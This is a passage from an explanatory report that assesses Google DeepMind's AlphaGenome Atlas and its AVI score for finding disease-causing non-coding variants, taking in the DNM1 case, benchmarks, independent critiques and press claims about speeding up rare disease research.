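The DNM1 variant also can't get the highest score for a splicing error. An RNA experiment can be worth up to eight points if it shows that a variant destroys a gene's function and if losing one copy of that gene causes the disease, but losing one copy of DNM1 doesn't cause the disease. The two points in the table are the usual value for a change in a protein's length.

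These rules limit how far a better prediction can support a diagnosis. GeneBe's tally includes minus four points for computational evidence. Replacing those with the one point allowed for a splicing prediction would raise the total to three, which is still uncertain significance. The three more points needed for "likely pathogenic" would have to come from experiments, relatives or other patients.

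Laboratories give some prediction programs more than one point after checking their scores against large sets of known variants, but AlphaGenome isn't ready for that. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* quotes AlphaGenome's developers warning that calibration "might also differ for different classes of variants". The AVI score is a poor substitute because it is only a rank.

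### Altered splicing, a harmful protein and a sick child

Calling the variant the cause of the disease involves three separate claims: that it alters splicing, that the resulting protein is harmful, and that this explains the patient's illness.

The evidence for altered splicing is strong. AlphaGenome and Pangolin both predicted the false splice site, and the saturation screen confirmed it in cultured cells. RNA from the patient's own cells would be even stronger evidence. The test that Harms and colleagues ran on the Hamburg boy's skin cells should also work for this variant, but neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn mentions such a test.

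No published experiment shows that the longer protein is harmful. The evidence for harm comes from similar variants. The closest is the Hamburg boy's, which LOVD lists as likely pathogenic, but that evidence comes from one patient, and the harm in his case is also an inference.

There is better evidence that the variant found in eight earlier patients causes disease. NCBI's *NM_004408.4(DNM1):c.1335+1638G>A AND not provided*, a ClinVar record, lists two submissions that classify it as pathogenic. That variant adds two amino acids at the start of the exon 10a segment, and this patient's variant adds thirteen. If the protein fails with two extra amino acids, it will probably fail with thirteen. The main alternative is that the longer protein is so unstable that the cell destroys it, leaving no faulty protein to interfere with the normal one.

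The claim about this particular patient needs evidence from the family. A variant shared with a healthy parent would be a poor explanation, but if neither parent has it, coincidence becomes hard to believe. The two earlier variants lie within 46 letters of exon 10a. Supposing that a child's 75 or so new variants fall evenly across 3.2 billion letters, the chance that one lands in that stretch is:

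```
75 × 46 / 3,200,000,000  =  about 1 in 930,000
```

The researchers would have been just as interested in a similar finding in another epilepsy gene, so that figure overstates the evidence. But even if all 565 genes on the Stockholm hospital's epilepsy panel had an equally suspicious stretch of the same length, the chance of a new variant in any of those stretches would be only about 1 in 1,600. Parental testing could therefore provide stronger evidence here than the standard four points suggest, because earlier patients had already drawn attention to this part of the gene.

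A laboratory would also have to rule out other explanations. The patient might have a second damaging variant elsewhere, or symptoms that don't fit DNM1 encephalopathy. Kahn describes the disease only as "epileptic encephalopathy", which covers many other disorders too.

### From a research finding to a diagnosis

Google DeepMind states in its announcement that AlphaGenome is neither validated nor approved for clinical use and that its predictions are not a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. Kahn reports that the preprint describes the Atlas as a research tool that can supply only part of the evidence for a clinical diagnosis. The preprint also describes gaps in the training data and difficulty with indirect effects, such as a variant that changes the amount of a regulatory protein, which then affects other genes.

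Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told reporters that AlphaGenome does well on some kinds of variant, including those that affect splicing, but can miss others, particularly in enhancers (DNA sequences that boost a gene's activity, often from far away). The DNM1 variant is thus of a kind for which the developers expect AlphaGenome to be reliable. Avsec also said that researchers should not treat its predictions as "the universal truth".

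The patient can still be diagnosed despite the warning about clinical use. Once researchers know where the variant is, a clinical laboratory can test for it with ordinary methods and classify it without AlphaGenome. Researchers used the Atlas to find the variant, but it contributed none of the eight points in the illustrative tally.

In the United States, a laboratory that reports results for a patient's diagnosis or treatment must be certified under a federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments. Research laboratories often lack this certification. If the Broad researchers found the variant in research data, a certified laboratory would usually test for it again, preferably in a fresh sample, to guard against sequencing errors and mislabelled tubes. The laboratory would normally test both parents at the same time, then classify the variant and issue a report. The family must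 also have agreed to receive results from the research.

A doctor or genetic counsellor then has to decide whether the reported variant explains the child's illness and discuss it with the family. Doctors can generally act on a "likely pathogenic" variant, but they are advised not to base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance. For a disorder like this one, a diagnosis can end years of testing and help parents who are considering another child. If the variant is new in the child, the risk to a brother or sister is low but not zero, because a parent may have the variant in some egg or sperm cells even when a blood test doesn't find it. The parents could also choose to test a future pregnancy for the variant.

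Google DeepMind describes the case as solved, but neither its posts nor Kahn's article says whether a clinical laboratory has confirmed the variant or whether the family has received a diagnosis.

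## How well does the score find causal variants beyond this case?

In Google DeepMind's own tests, AVI ranked known disease variants in introns much better than rival scores did. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a benchmark of AVI. Outside researchers have had some success with AlphaGenome itself, though one study found a serious problem with how it scores variants that affect gene expression.

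The DNM1 case can't provide a success rate because the public accounts don't give the exact number of cases the Broad researchers searched. A company launching a product also has a reason to publicise a successful case.

### The top 50 candidates

The most useful test for a diagnostic laboratory would use patients whose causal variant is already known. Researchers would rank each patient's variants by AVI score without using the diagnosis, then check where the causal variant ranked.

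According to a second-hand report, the causal variant was among AVI's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of rare disease cases, compared with 12.5% for existing methods. This result is unconfirmed. Google DeepMind calls AVI "best-in-class" on many rare disease benchmarks in its announcement but gives no numbers, and Switzerland Omics doesn't mention the result in its account of the preprint.

If the figure is right, a laboratory that checked 50 variants per patient would find the cause more than twice as often with AVI, but would still miss it in seven out of ten cases. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many variants the researchers ranked. A random ranking would put the cause in the top 50 half the time if there were 100 variants, but almost never if there were 5 million.

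### Sorting known variants

Cheng and colleagues also tested AVI on variants that laboratories had classified as pathogenic or benign in ClinVar. They measured how well AVI and other scores separated the two groups, using AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Google DeepMind's results for five types of variant are:

| Type of variant | AVI | Best rival | Name of rival |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
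| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD |
| 3′ untranslated region | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| 5′ untranslated region | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

A synonymous variant changes a letter of coding DNA but leaves the amino acid the same. The untranslated regions are the parts of a mature messenger RNA before (5′) and after (3′) the protein-coding sequence. The GPN-Star models score variants by comparing the DNA of many species.

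AVI has a large lead in three of the four categories of variants that don't change the protein. In the fourth, the 5′ untranslated region, it trails by 0.01, effectively a tie. Its lead on protein-altering variants is small because older scores already handled those well. AUPRC can't be compared across rows, because even a random ranking gets a higher value when a larger share of the variants is pathogenic. The figures for the 5′ region may be low partly because few of its variants in ClinVar are pathogenic.

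AVI would probably add less for a laboratory that already uses SpliceAI than the intronic result suggests. GPN-Star-V, the best competing score in that row, is a conservation model that doesn't predict splicing. Most known disease variants in introns disrupt splicing, and SpliceAI almost matched AlphaGenome in the DNM1 screen. SpliceAI would probably score at least 0.44 here, so the comparison may have included only general-purpose scores.

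Known intronic variants also tend to be close to exons, because laboratories look there. A score could work well on them but poorly on variants deep inside introns.

An AUPRC of 0.76 doesn't mean that a laboratory would find 76% of causal variants, or that 76% of high-scoring variants would be harmful. ClinVar has a much larger share of harmful variants than a patient's list of candidates. In this invented example, a score flags 80% of harmful variants and about 1% of harmless ones:

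| | Benchmark | One patient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful variants | 50 | 1 |
| Harmless variants | 950 | 999 |
| Harmful variants flagged | 40 | 0.8 on average |
| Harmless variants flagged | 10 | 10.5 on average |
| Share of flagged variants that are harmful | 80% | 7% |

The score is equally good in both columns. The patient's list has more false alarms than real findings because it contains only one harmful variant.

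### Evidence shared by ClinVar and AVI

Switzerland Omics objects that ClinVar is not a fully independent test. Laboratories classify variants partly by their frequency in gnomAD, their conservation and the output of prediction programs. AVI was trained on gnomAD frequencies and uses conservation as an input. If a laboratory calls a variant benign because it is common, AVI will probably give it a low score for the same reason. The two then agree even though AVI has predicted nothing about the variant's effect.

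Cheng and colleagues trained AVI on frequency, not clinical classifications, so it can't simply have memorised those in ClinVar. That is a strength, but AVI and ClinVar still share frequency as evidence. A stricter test would compare pathogenic variants with equally rare benign ones, so that frequency couldn't help tell them apart. Switzerland Omics doesn't report such a test.

Shared evidence also helps CADD and the GPN-Star models, since they rely on conservation, but it may help AVI more in introns. Laboratories often use SpliceAI to classify intronic variants, and AlphaGenome will usually give a high splicing prediction to a variant that SpliceAI flags. GPN-Star-V doesn't benefit from this overlap, so some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.44 could come from how laboratories assign the labels.

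### Ten gene-editing screens

Laboratory measurements avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's classification. In saturation genome editing, researchers run a saturation screen on the cells' own chromosomes, giving different cells different changes. They often choose a gene that the cells need to survive, so cells with a damaging change die out. The researchers then sequence the remaining cells to see which changes have become rarer.

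Switzerland Omics reports that AVI had the highest Spearman correlation with the measured effects in eight of ten such screens, none of which the developers had used to build the score. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with five variants:

```
measured rank      1   2   3   4   5
predicted rank     2   1   3   5   4
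difference         1   1   0   1   1

correlation = 1 - 6 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / (5 × (25 - 1)) = 0.8
```

AVI's eight wins in ten screens are unlikely to be pure luck. Against one equally good rival, it would win at least eight about 5% of the time, and less often against more such rivals. But Switzerland Omics doesn't report the correlations or the margins, and a score can come first with a mediocre correlation if the others do worse.

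Screens like these usually cover exons and the few DNA letters on either side. They are good evidence that AVI ranks changes to proteins and nearby splice sites well, but weaker evidence of how well it ranks variants deep inside introns.

### Blood proteins in 54,000 people

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that affect blood protein levels. The data covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study.

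Each rare variant occurs in too few people to test alone, so geneticists group the variants in a region and test whether people who have any of them differ from everyone else. This works poorly if most variants in the group have no effect. Hawkes kept only the variants that scored in the top 1% on AlphaGenome or AVI, then applied standard statistical tests.

The clearest example is a region near the gene PLA2G7, with figures from Switzerland Omics:

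| Variants included | Number of variants | P-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rare variants | 526 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Those chosen by JARVIS, an older score | 33 | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

A smaller P-value means chance is a less likely explanation. The first result's P-value wasn't small enough to count as a discovery, because the study tested so many combinations of regions and proteins. People with one of AVI's four variants had, on average, 1.73 standard deviations less of the protein, which is a large effect. If the other 522 variants had no effect and all 526 were equally common, the average effect across the whole group would be about 0.013 standard deviations.

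Across all the proteins, the Atlas increased the number of independent non-coding associations by 22%. Hawkes also applied it to body mass index and identified 19 regions for further study, according to Google DeepMind.

The result is good evidence that AVI's top 1% contains more variants with real effects than an unfiltered group. The researchers measured the proteins directly, so the result avoids ClinVar's labelling problem. But the tests assess variants in groups, so they can't show which of the four PLA2G7 variants lowers the protein, or whether it does so in the way AlphaGenome predicts. Switzerland Omics adds that AVI's success can't automatically be credited to AlphaGenome, because conservation and the training on frequency may also have contributed.

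The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* says that a higher score means a variant is more likely to cause disease. This is a stronger claim than the study makes, because most of these variants shift the level of a blood protein, which may not make anyone ill.

### A second family with a hidden splicing error

*AlphaGenome identifies a deep intronic variant in a family with PLA2G6-associated neurodegeneration*, a preprint about two siblings with early-onset parkinsonism, describes the closest parallel to the DNM1 case. Their symptoms suggested a disease caused by faults in both copies of the gene PLA2G6. Exome, genome and long-read sequencing, plus a test for missing or duplicated exons, had found a variant in only one copy.

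The researchers therefore looked for a second variant in the other copy. They used AlphaGenome to score the 91 non-coding variants within a million letters of the gene that both siblings shared with their father. The one that stood out was 355 letters into an intron. AlphaGenome predicted that it would create a false intron end and make cells include an extra 160-letter exon.

The extra exon is 160 bases long, which is not a multiple of three, so it would probably ruin the protein. That would count against a variant in DNM1 being the cause of disease, but geneticists would expect this kind of damage in a recessive disease.

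AlphaGenome also predicted that the splicing error would be detectable in blood. The researchers then found RNA fragments that crossed the false junction in data from an unrelated person with the same variant. Although the RNA didn't come from the siblings, this evidence confirmed that the variant alters splicing and completed their diagnosis nearly two decades after their symptoms began.

The case shows that AlphaGenome can find a pseudoexon, which is harder than finding a lengthened exon like the one in DNM1. But the search was much narrower because the symptoms and the first variant had already pointed to one gene, leaving only 91 candidates. The researchers also used AlphaGenome directly rather than the AVI score.

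Briefly's *How DeepMind's genome AI could help solve rare disease mysteries* describes the Undiagnosed Hackathon, where researchers used AlphaGenome while trying to solve 29 undiagnosed conditions. The article doesn't give the number solved or the number of solutions that depended on the model, so we can't estimate a success rate from it.

### Editing a blood group gene

*AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about the activity of RHD, the gene that determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive or Rh-negative. Changes to the RHD protein don't fully explain why some people make less of it than others, so the researchers searched for non-coding variants that might reduce its production.

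They scored variants in and around the gene with AlphaGenome. They then looked for variants with a strong predicted effect that occur in at least one population database but that nobody had studied in detail. Finally, they edited the DNA of K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line that makes the RHD protein. One edit targeted a high-scoring variant, and another targeted a low-scoring variant twelve letters away.

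The high-scoring edit had a much larger effect on the amounts of RHD RNA and of protein at the cell surface, which fits the predictions. The two sites are so close together that their general location can't explain the difference.

However, the editing tool also changed other DNA letters near the high-scoring site. AlphaGenome had predicted that those changes would also lower RHD, so the result agrees with the model, but Liu and colleagues can't attribute it to one letter. Two sites are also far too few to estimate how often the model is right.

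### What outsiders have done with the Atlas

Outside researchers began to use the Atlas within weeks of its release, but the first examples don't test how well it works. *GIA* (2026), a study of ageing, cites the Atlas as a way to compare variants without new experiments. The study uses AlphaGenome's blood predictions to examine variants associated with chemical marks on DNA that change with age.

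*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI system that gathers evidence about what a variant does. As a cross-check, its developers looked up a single variant, rs6983267, and reported an AVI score of 0.570, which they describe as high predicted impact. This description is puzzling because, if 0.570 is the ranked score, about 88% of SNVs would score at least as high, putting the variant near the bottom. If it is the raw score, which the Atlas also provides, it is hard to interpret without the corresponding rank.

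The detailed predictions were more informative. They included a change in the binding of two gene-regulating proteins, FOXA1 and KLF6, that was consistent with evidence ARGUS had gathered from other databases. But ARGUS's developers kept the Atlas results out of the system's decisions, and one variant can't show how accurate AVI is.

### A published weakness in AlphaGenome

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* is the most detailed criticism so far. It tests whether an AlphaGenome expression score means the same thing in different parts of the genome, which matters because a whole-genome search has to compare variants from different places.

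The study compared the spread of AlphaGenome's predictions with the spread of laboratory measurements in each of 15 control sequences, covering 20,549 variants in total. Within 500 letters of the start of a gene, the predictions typically varied 2.3 times as widely as the measurements. In sequences at least 10,000 letters away, they varied only about a tenth as widely. A score of 0.1 that is ordinary near the start of a gene could therefore be extreme far away from it.

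As a result, ranking all the variants together worked badly. AlphaGenome's expression scores had an AUC of about 0.56. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen variant with a measured effect above one without, so random scores would give 0.5. Adjusting the scores separately for each sequence raised the AUC to 0.59, but with only 15 sequences the improvement could be due to chance.

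AlphaGenome did better within some individual sequences. One of them controls TERT, a gene that many cancers switch back on. AlphaGenome ranked C228T, the variant with the strongest measured effect there, 14th of 777. That is in the top 2%, so a researcher who checked the first 20 variants would have found it, although the study presents this result as a failure. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.52 for TERT in brain tumour cells, but close to zero for two of the other sequences.

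Part of the distance problem may come from the experiments. They measured each control sequence outside its natural place in the genome, typically in an artificial construct close to a test gene. A sequence that normally acts from 100,000 letters away could have a much larger effect there than in the chromosome. AlphaGenome predicts the effect at the natural distance, so some of its predictions of small effects could be correct. But the developers acknowledge that distant control sequences are difficult for the model, so the experiments are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

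The study came out in July 2026, before AVI, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the new score. AVI could have the same problem, because one of its 18 inputs is AlphaGenome's expression prediction and none gives the distance to a gene. The other inputs could compensate. For example, AlphaGenome's predictions of how open the DNA is shrink much less with distance than its expression predictions do. The study didn't test splicing, so it gives no reason to doubt the DNM1 result.

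This evidence is compatible with AlphaGenome's strong benchmark results, because a model can do better than other models and still produce scores that researchers can't safely compare across the genome. Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

A laboratory that mixes up two versions of the reference genome could get a plausible score for the wrong variant. In the study, AlphaGenome's online service received the position of C228T from the older version, hg19, which is 115 letters away from its position in hg38. The service returned a score without a warning, even though the original letter in the request didn't match the letter at that position in hg38.

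### Choosing the variants first

Switzerland Omics proposes a test that would avoid many of these weaknesses. Researchers would choose in advance a large set of variants of uncertain significance that nobody had studied in the laboratory, covering several predicted mechanisms, such as altered splicing and weaker binding by control proteins. They would then put the variants into suitable cells, lab-grown tissue or, where justified, animals, and compare the results with the predictions.

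Using uncertain variants would remove the circularity, because they have no existing label that could rest on the same evidence as the score. The researchers would also have to decide exactly what to compare before the experiment. The Atlas has about 15,000 predicted changes for each variant, so someone who searched them afterward could almost always find a few that matched the results.

Some invented results show what such a test could reveal:

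| Variant | Prediction | Laboratory result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nerve cells use a false splice site 60% of the time | 55% | Correct |
| B | Nerve cells use a false splice site 60% of the time | 8% | Right effect, wrong size |
| C | Liver cells make half as much RNA from a gene | No change | False alarm |
| D | No effect | RNA falls by 70% | Missed |

The test would need to include low-scoring variants like D, or it could not detect causal variants that the score misses. It would also need to be fairly large. If 80 of 100 high-scoring variants behaved as predicted, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be roughly 71% to 87%. Switzerland Omics argues that a project of this size is reasonable for Google DeepMind and its partners, though demanding for an ordinary computational laboratory.

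Such a test would measure how well AlphaGenome predicts molecular effects, but not how many patients get a diagnosis. To measure the diagnosis rate, researchers could take a fixed group of unsolved cases, list AVI's top candidates for each patient before doing any laboratory work, and report every case in which the list did not lead to a diagnosis.

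## Do press reports that the Atlas could speed up rare disease research hold up?

The reports are right about the first two stages of research. The Atlas saves researchers from computing predictions, and its score can improve their choice of which variants to examine first. Testing variants in the laboratory, classifying them and returning results to a family take about as long as before. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much time the Atlas saves or how many more diagnoses it leads to.

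### What the reports claimed

The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) makes the claim in its headline but quotes nobody and gives no figure for the time saved. Kahn suggests in Fortune that the Atlas could speed up both the understanding of genetic diseases and the search for cures. The DNM1 case doesn't support the claim about cures, because no treatment is known to have come from it. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* covers genetic disease in general and doesn't mention the DNM1 case.

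All three articles came out on 8 September 2026, the day of the release, as did a news report in the journal Nature. Few people outside the project had used the Atlas by then, so reporters relied heavily on Google DeepMind and its collaborators. Kahn quotes Pushmeet Kohli and Žiga Avsec, who work for the company, and Gareth Hawkes and Julia Zeitlinger, scientists who contributed to the Atlas. Kahn also quotes Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, which plans to add the AVI score to its software. None of the three articles quotes Covill, O'Donnell-Luria or anyone who runs a diagnostic laboratory.

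Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, who is not on Google DeepMind's list of contributors, told Scientific American that the Atlas could streamline his laboratory's work "because we don't actually have to compute anything". Researchers there can look up the results instead.

Martin Kircher, a bioinformatician who helped develop the rival score CADD, was more cautious, saying in Nature that predictions will not replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases. His point about diagnosis is compatible with Sebat's remark, which was about computing. In the DNM1 case, the researchers could look up the prediction but still needed a laboratory screen to confirm it.

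### Errors and omissions

Google DeepMind presents the Exeter and Broad work as two separate projects. In the Exeter project, Hawkes searched UK Biobank for variants that affect blood proteins and body mass index. The DNM1 variant came from the Broad researchers' work with the GREGoR Consortium. The Next Web first describes the projects separately, but its summary wrongly combines them, saying that a British researcher used the model on British public data and got a result that an American institute checked in the laboratory.

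The mix-up makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it implies that a second group independently confirmed the DNM1 variant. The same collaboration made the prediction, found the variant and reported the test.

The Exeter study also isn't about rare disease. Its 22% gain was in statistical associations in the general population, so we can't use it to work out how many more patients would get a diagnosis.

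All three articles, like Google DeepMind's announcement, describe the AVI score as a combination of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. This description omits conservation, which is also an input, and the use of rarity to train the score. A reader could wrongly conclude that a high score for a non-coding variant always reflects a prediction about gene regulation.

Kahn writes that researchers previously had to run such a model one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory. But laboratories already had tables of precomputed scores from SpliceAI and CADD. Switzerland Omics also mentions dbNSFP, a long-standing collection of such scores, mainly for variants that affect proteins or splicing. None of the three articles mentions that SpliceAI and Pangolin almost matched AlphaGenome in the DNM1 screen.

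Scientific American calls the Atlas "far less accurate" than the database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an earlier Google DeepMind model. The article gives no figures, and predictions of protein shape and of splicing changes have no common measure of accuracy. Kahn reports that Avsec made a milder version of the comparison and said the Atlas's predictions are accurate enough to guide further studies.

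### How much time could the Atlas save?

The Atlas saves far more computing for a group that studies large populations than for a laboratory with one patient, because the saving grows with the number of variants to be scored. At one second per variant on one high-end chip, AlphaGenome would need about 58 days to score the 5 million variants in a person's genome, but only 17 minutes for a list of 1,000 variants already filtered by rarity and gene. A study of many people might involve 50 million different variants, which would take 19 months.

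The Atlas also makes the predictions easier to get. Researchers previously had to write code to send variants to AlphaGenome's online service, which Google DeepMind told Nature about 9,000 had used. A geneticist who doesn't program can now check a variant on the Atlas's website without help.

The best evidence on shortlisting is the top-50 test from the previous section, in which AVI scored 29.5% and CADD 12.5%. Kahn attributes this result to the preprint and adds that the test used GREGoR cases that researchers had already solved. For every 100 such patients, a laboratory would find about 17 more causes with AVI than with CADD, but reviewing each patient would take just as long.

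Diagnostic laboratories, however, use more than a general score to rank variants. The Stockholm hospital's ranking software put more than 99% of causal variants in the top 50, but the test included only variants the hospital had already found. Laboratories would probably get the most from AVI by adding it to their existing filters for inheritance, relevant genes and symptoms.

AVI could even lengthen the review for a laboratory that currently ignores deep intronic variants. If each patient has 1,000 rare variants in the introns of relevant genes, about three would score 25 or more by chance, which adds 300 variants for every 100 patients. Assuming ten minutes per variant, an invented figure, reviewing them would take 50 hours. Pitsava and colleagues found deep intronic causes in 1.4% of families, so the laboratory might gain one or two diagnoses, which many would consider worth the extra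 work.

Once a variant is on the shortlist, the Atlas can help researchers choose an experiment and a tissue to test, but it doesn't make the experiment faster. It helps very little with classification, because a splicing prediction adds at most one point. Confirming the variant in a certified laboratory and explaining the result to the family take as long as before.

Here is an invented timetable for one patient, starting when the laboratory has a filtered list of 1,000 variants:

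| Stage | Without the Atlas | With the Atlas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing predictions | 17 minutes | Almost none |
| Shortlisting | 2 days | 1 day |
| Laboratory testing | 90 days | 90 days |
| Classification | 10 days | 10 days |
| Confirmation and return to the family | 40 days | 40 days |
| Total | About 142 days | About 141 days |

Even if the Atlas halved the time spent on shortlisting, the family would get the result only one day sooner. It could save much more time for patients who have no candidate variant, because they may wait years for one. The siblings with the PLA2G6 variant got their diagnosis nearly two decades after their symptoms began. If AVI leads a researcher in 2026 to a variant that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until 2031, the family gets its answer five years earlier, however long the experiments take.

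This is the most plausible way the Atlas could speed up rare disease research, but the time saved is hard to measure because nobody knows when the variant would otherwise have been found. Pangolin, for example, might also have led someone to the DNM1 variant. To measure the difference, researchers could randomly split a large set of unsolved cases, use AVI for half of them, and record the hours worked and the confirmed diagnoses in each group.

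### More candidates than laboratories can test

If the early stages become faster, candidates may wait longer for an experiment. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this across many fields. They analysed an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. They also surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

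The scientists in the survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and describes the problem as a gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate.

Other coverage of the survey makes similar points. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

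The survey covered many fields and many kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how the Atlas affects rare disease research. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates. Most of the study's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which have an interest in showing that AI saves time. That makes the less flattering result about backlogs more credible. Google DeepMind had also raised the issue in July, before it released the Atlas. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) named validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

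Rare disease genetics already has a backlog of unconfirmed candidates. The GREGoR Consortium has 844 people whose cases remain unsolved despite at least one candidate finding. The Atlas can add candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. The DNM1 screen covered 796 variants, and testing all 9 billion possible SNVs would take about 11 million screens of that size. Zeitlinger told Kahn that four decades of experiments have validated only a tiny share of the motifs that AlphaGenome predicts. Motifs are the short DNA sequences to which gene-regulating proteins attach.

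A laboratory can solve more cases even as its backlog grows. Suppose it can test ten variants a year. Without AVI, it finds 12 candidates each year, and one of the ten it tests causes disease. With AVI, it finds 40, and three of the ten it tests cause disease. The backlog now grows by 30 a year instead of two, but the laboratory solves three times as many cases. This benefit depends on whether AVI helps the laboratory choose variants that are more likely to cause disease, and the comparison with CADD gives some reason to think it does.

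### Who may use the Atlas

Researchers can use the Atlas for free for non-commercial work, through its website or AlphaGenome's programming interface. In September, Google DeepMind said commercial access through Google Cloud would come "soon", but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no announcement that it has begun. Kohli told reporters that even Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister drug-discovery company, would need a commercial licence, but he didn't give the terms. Scientific American contrasts this with the AlphaFold database, which was free to use.

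Companies can already run the AlphaGenome model on Google Cloud, so a commercial laboratory could compute predictions for a filtered list of variants in minutes without the Atlas. It wouldn't get AVI scores, because a separate model produces them.

The terms are less clear for the downloadable file of AVI scores. It reportedly has a permissive licence, which might let companies use the scores before commercial access to the full Atlas begins. Google DeepMind's two September posts don't mention such a licence, and Switzerland Omics lists the files without their terms. A laboratory would need to check the licence that comes with the file.

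Diagnostic laboratories may find it hard to tell whether their work counts as non-commercial. A company that sells genetic tests would probably need a commercial licence. A public hospital's status is less clear, because the same department may do research and charge for tests.

The Next Web points to a similar difficulty in European law. The EU's AI Act exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A January paper in npj Digital Medicine, which The Next Web cites, argues that this exemption is hard to apply because goals change and academic and commercial work often overlap within one project. A search that begins as research on unsolved cases and ends with a report to a family could be hard to classify for similar reasons.

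### What diagnostic laboratories can do now

Google DeepMind promotes the website to "clinical researchers", although AlphaGenome isn't approved for clinical use. Laboratories can still use it to find candidate variants to check with their usual tests.

The website is convenient for checking one variant, but a laboratory with thousands of patients needs the scores in its own software. Birney told Kahn that the European Bioinformatics Institute is working to add AVI to its Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program that labels each variant with its likely consequence. An analyst who might otherwise discard a variant because it is labeled "intronic" could then see that it has a high AVI score. Laboratories that download the scores also avoid sending patient data to an outside website.

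Before using AVI routinely, a laboratory could run it on cases it has already solved and choose a cut-off that finds most of the known causes without adding too many variants to review. The laboratory would have to repeat this check if the scores changed. They will probably change at some point, because Google DeepMind describes the Atlas as a baseline to improve on, and Gayoso and colleagues have already published a successor to the model behind it.

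Laboratories that can test RNA, or have a partner that can, have the most to gain from the Atlas. Others would mostly collect more variants of uncertain significance, which they usually can't report to patients.
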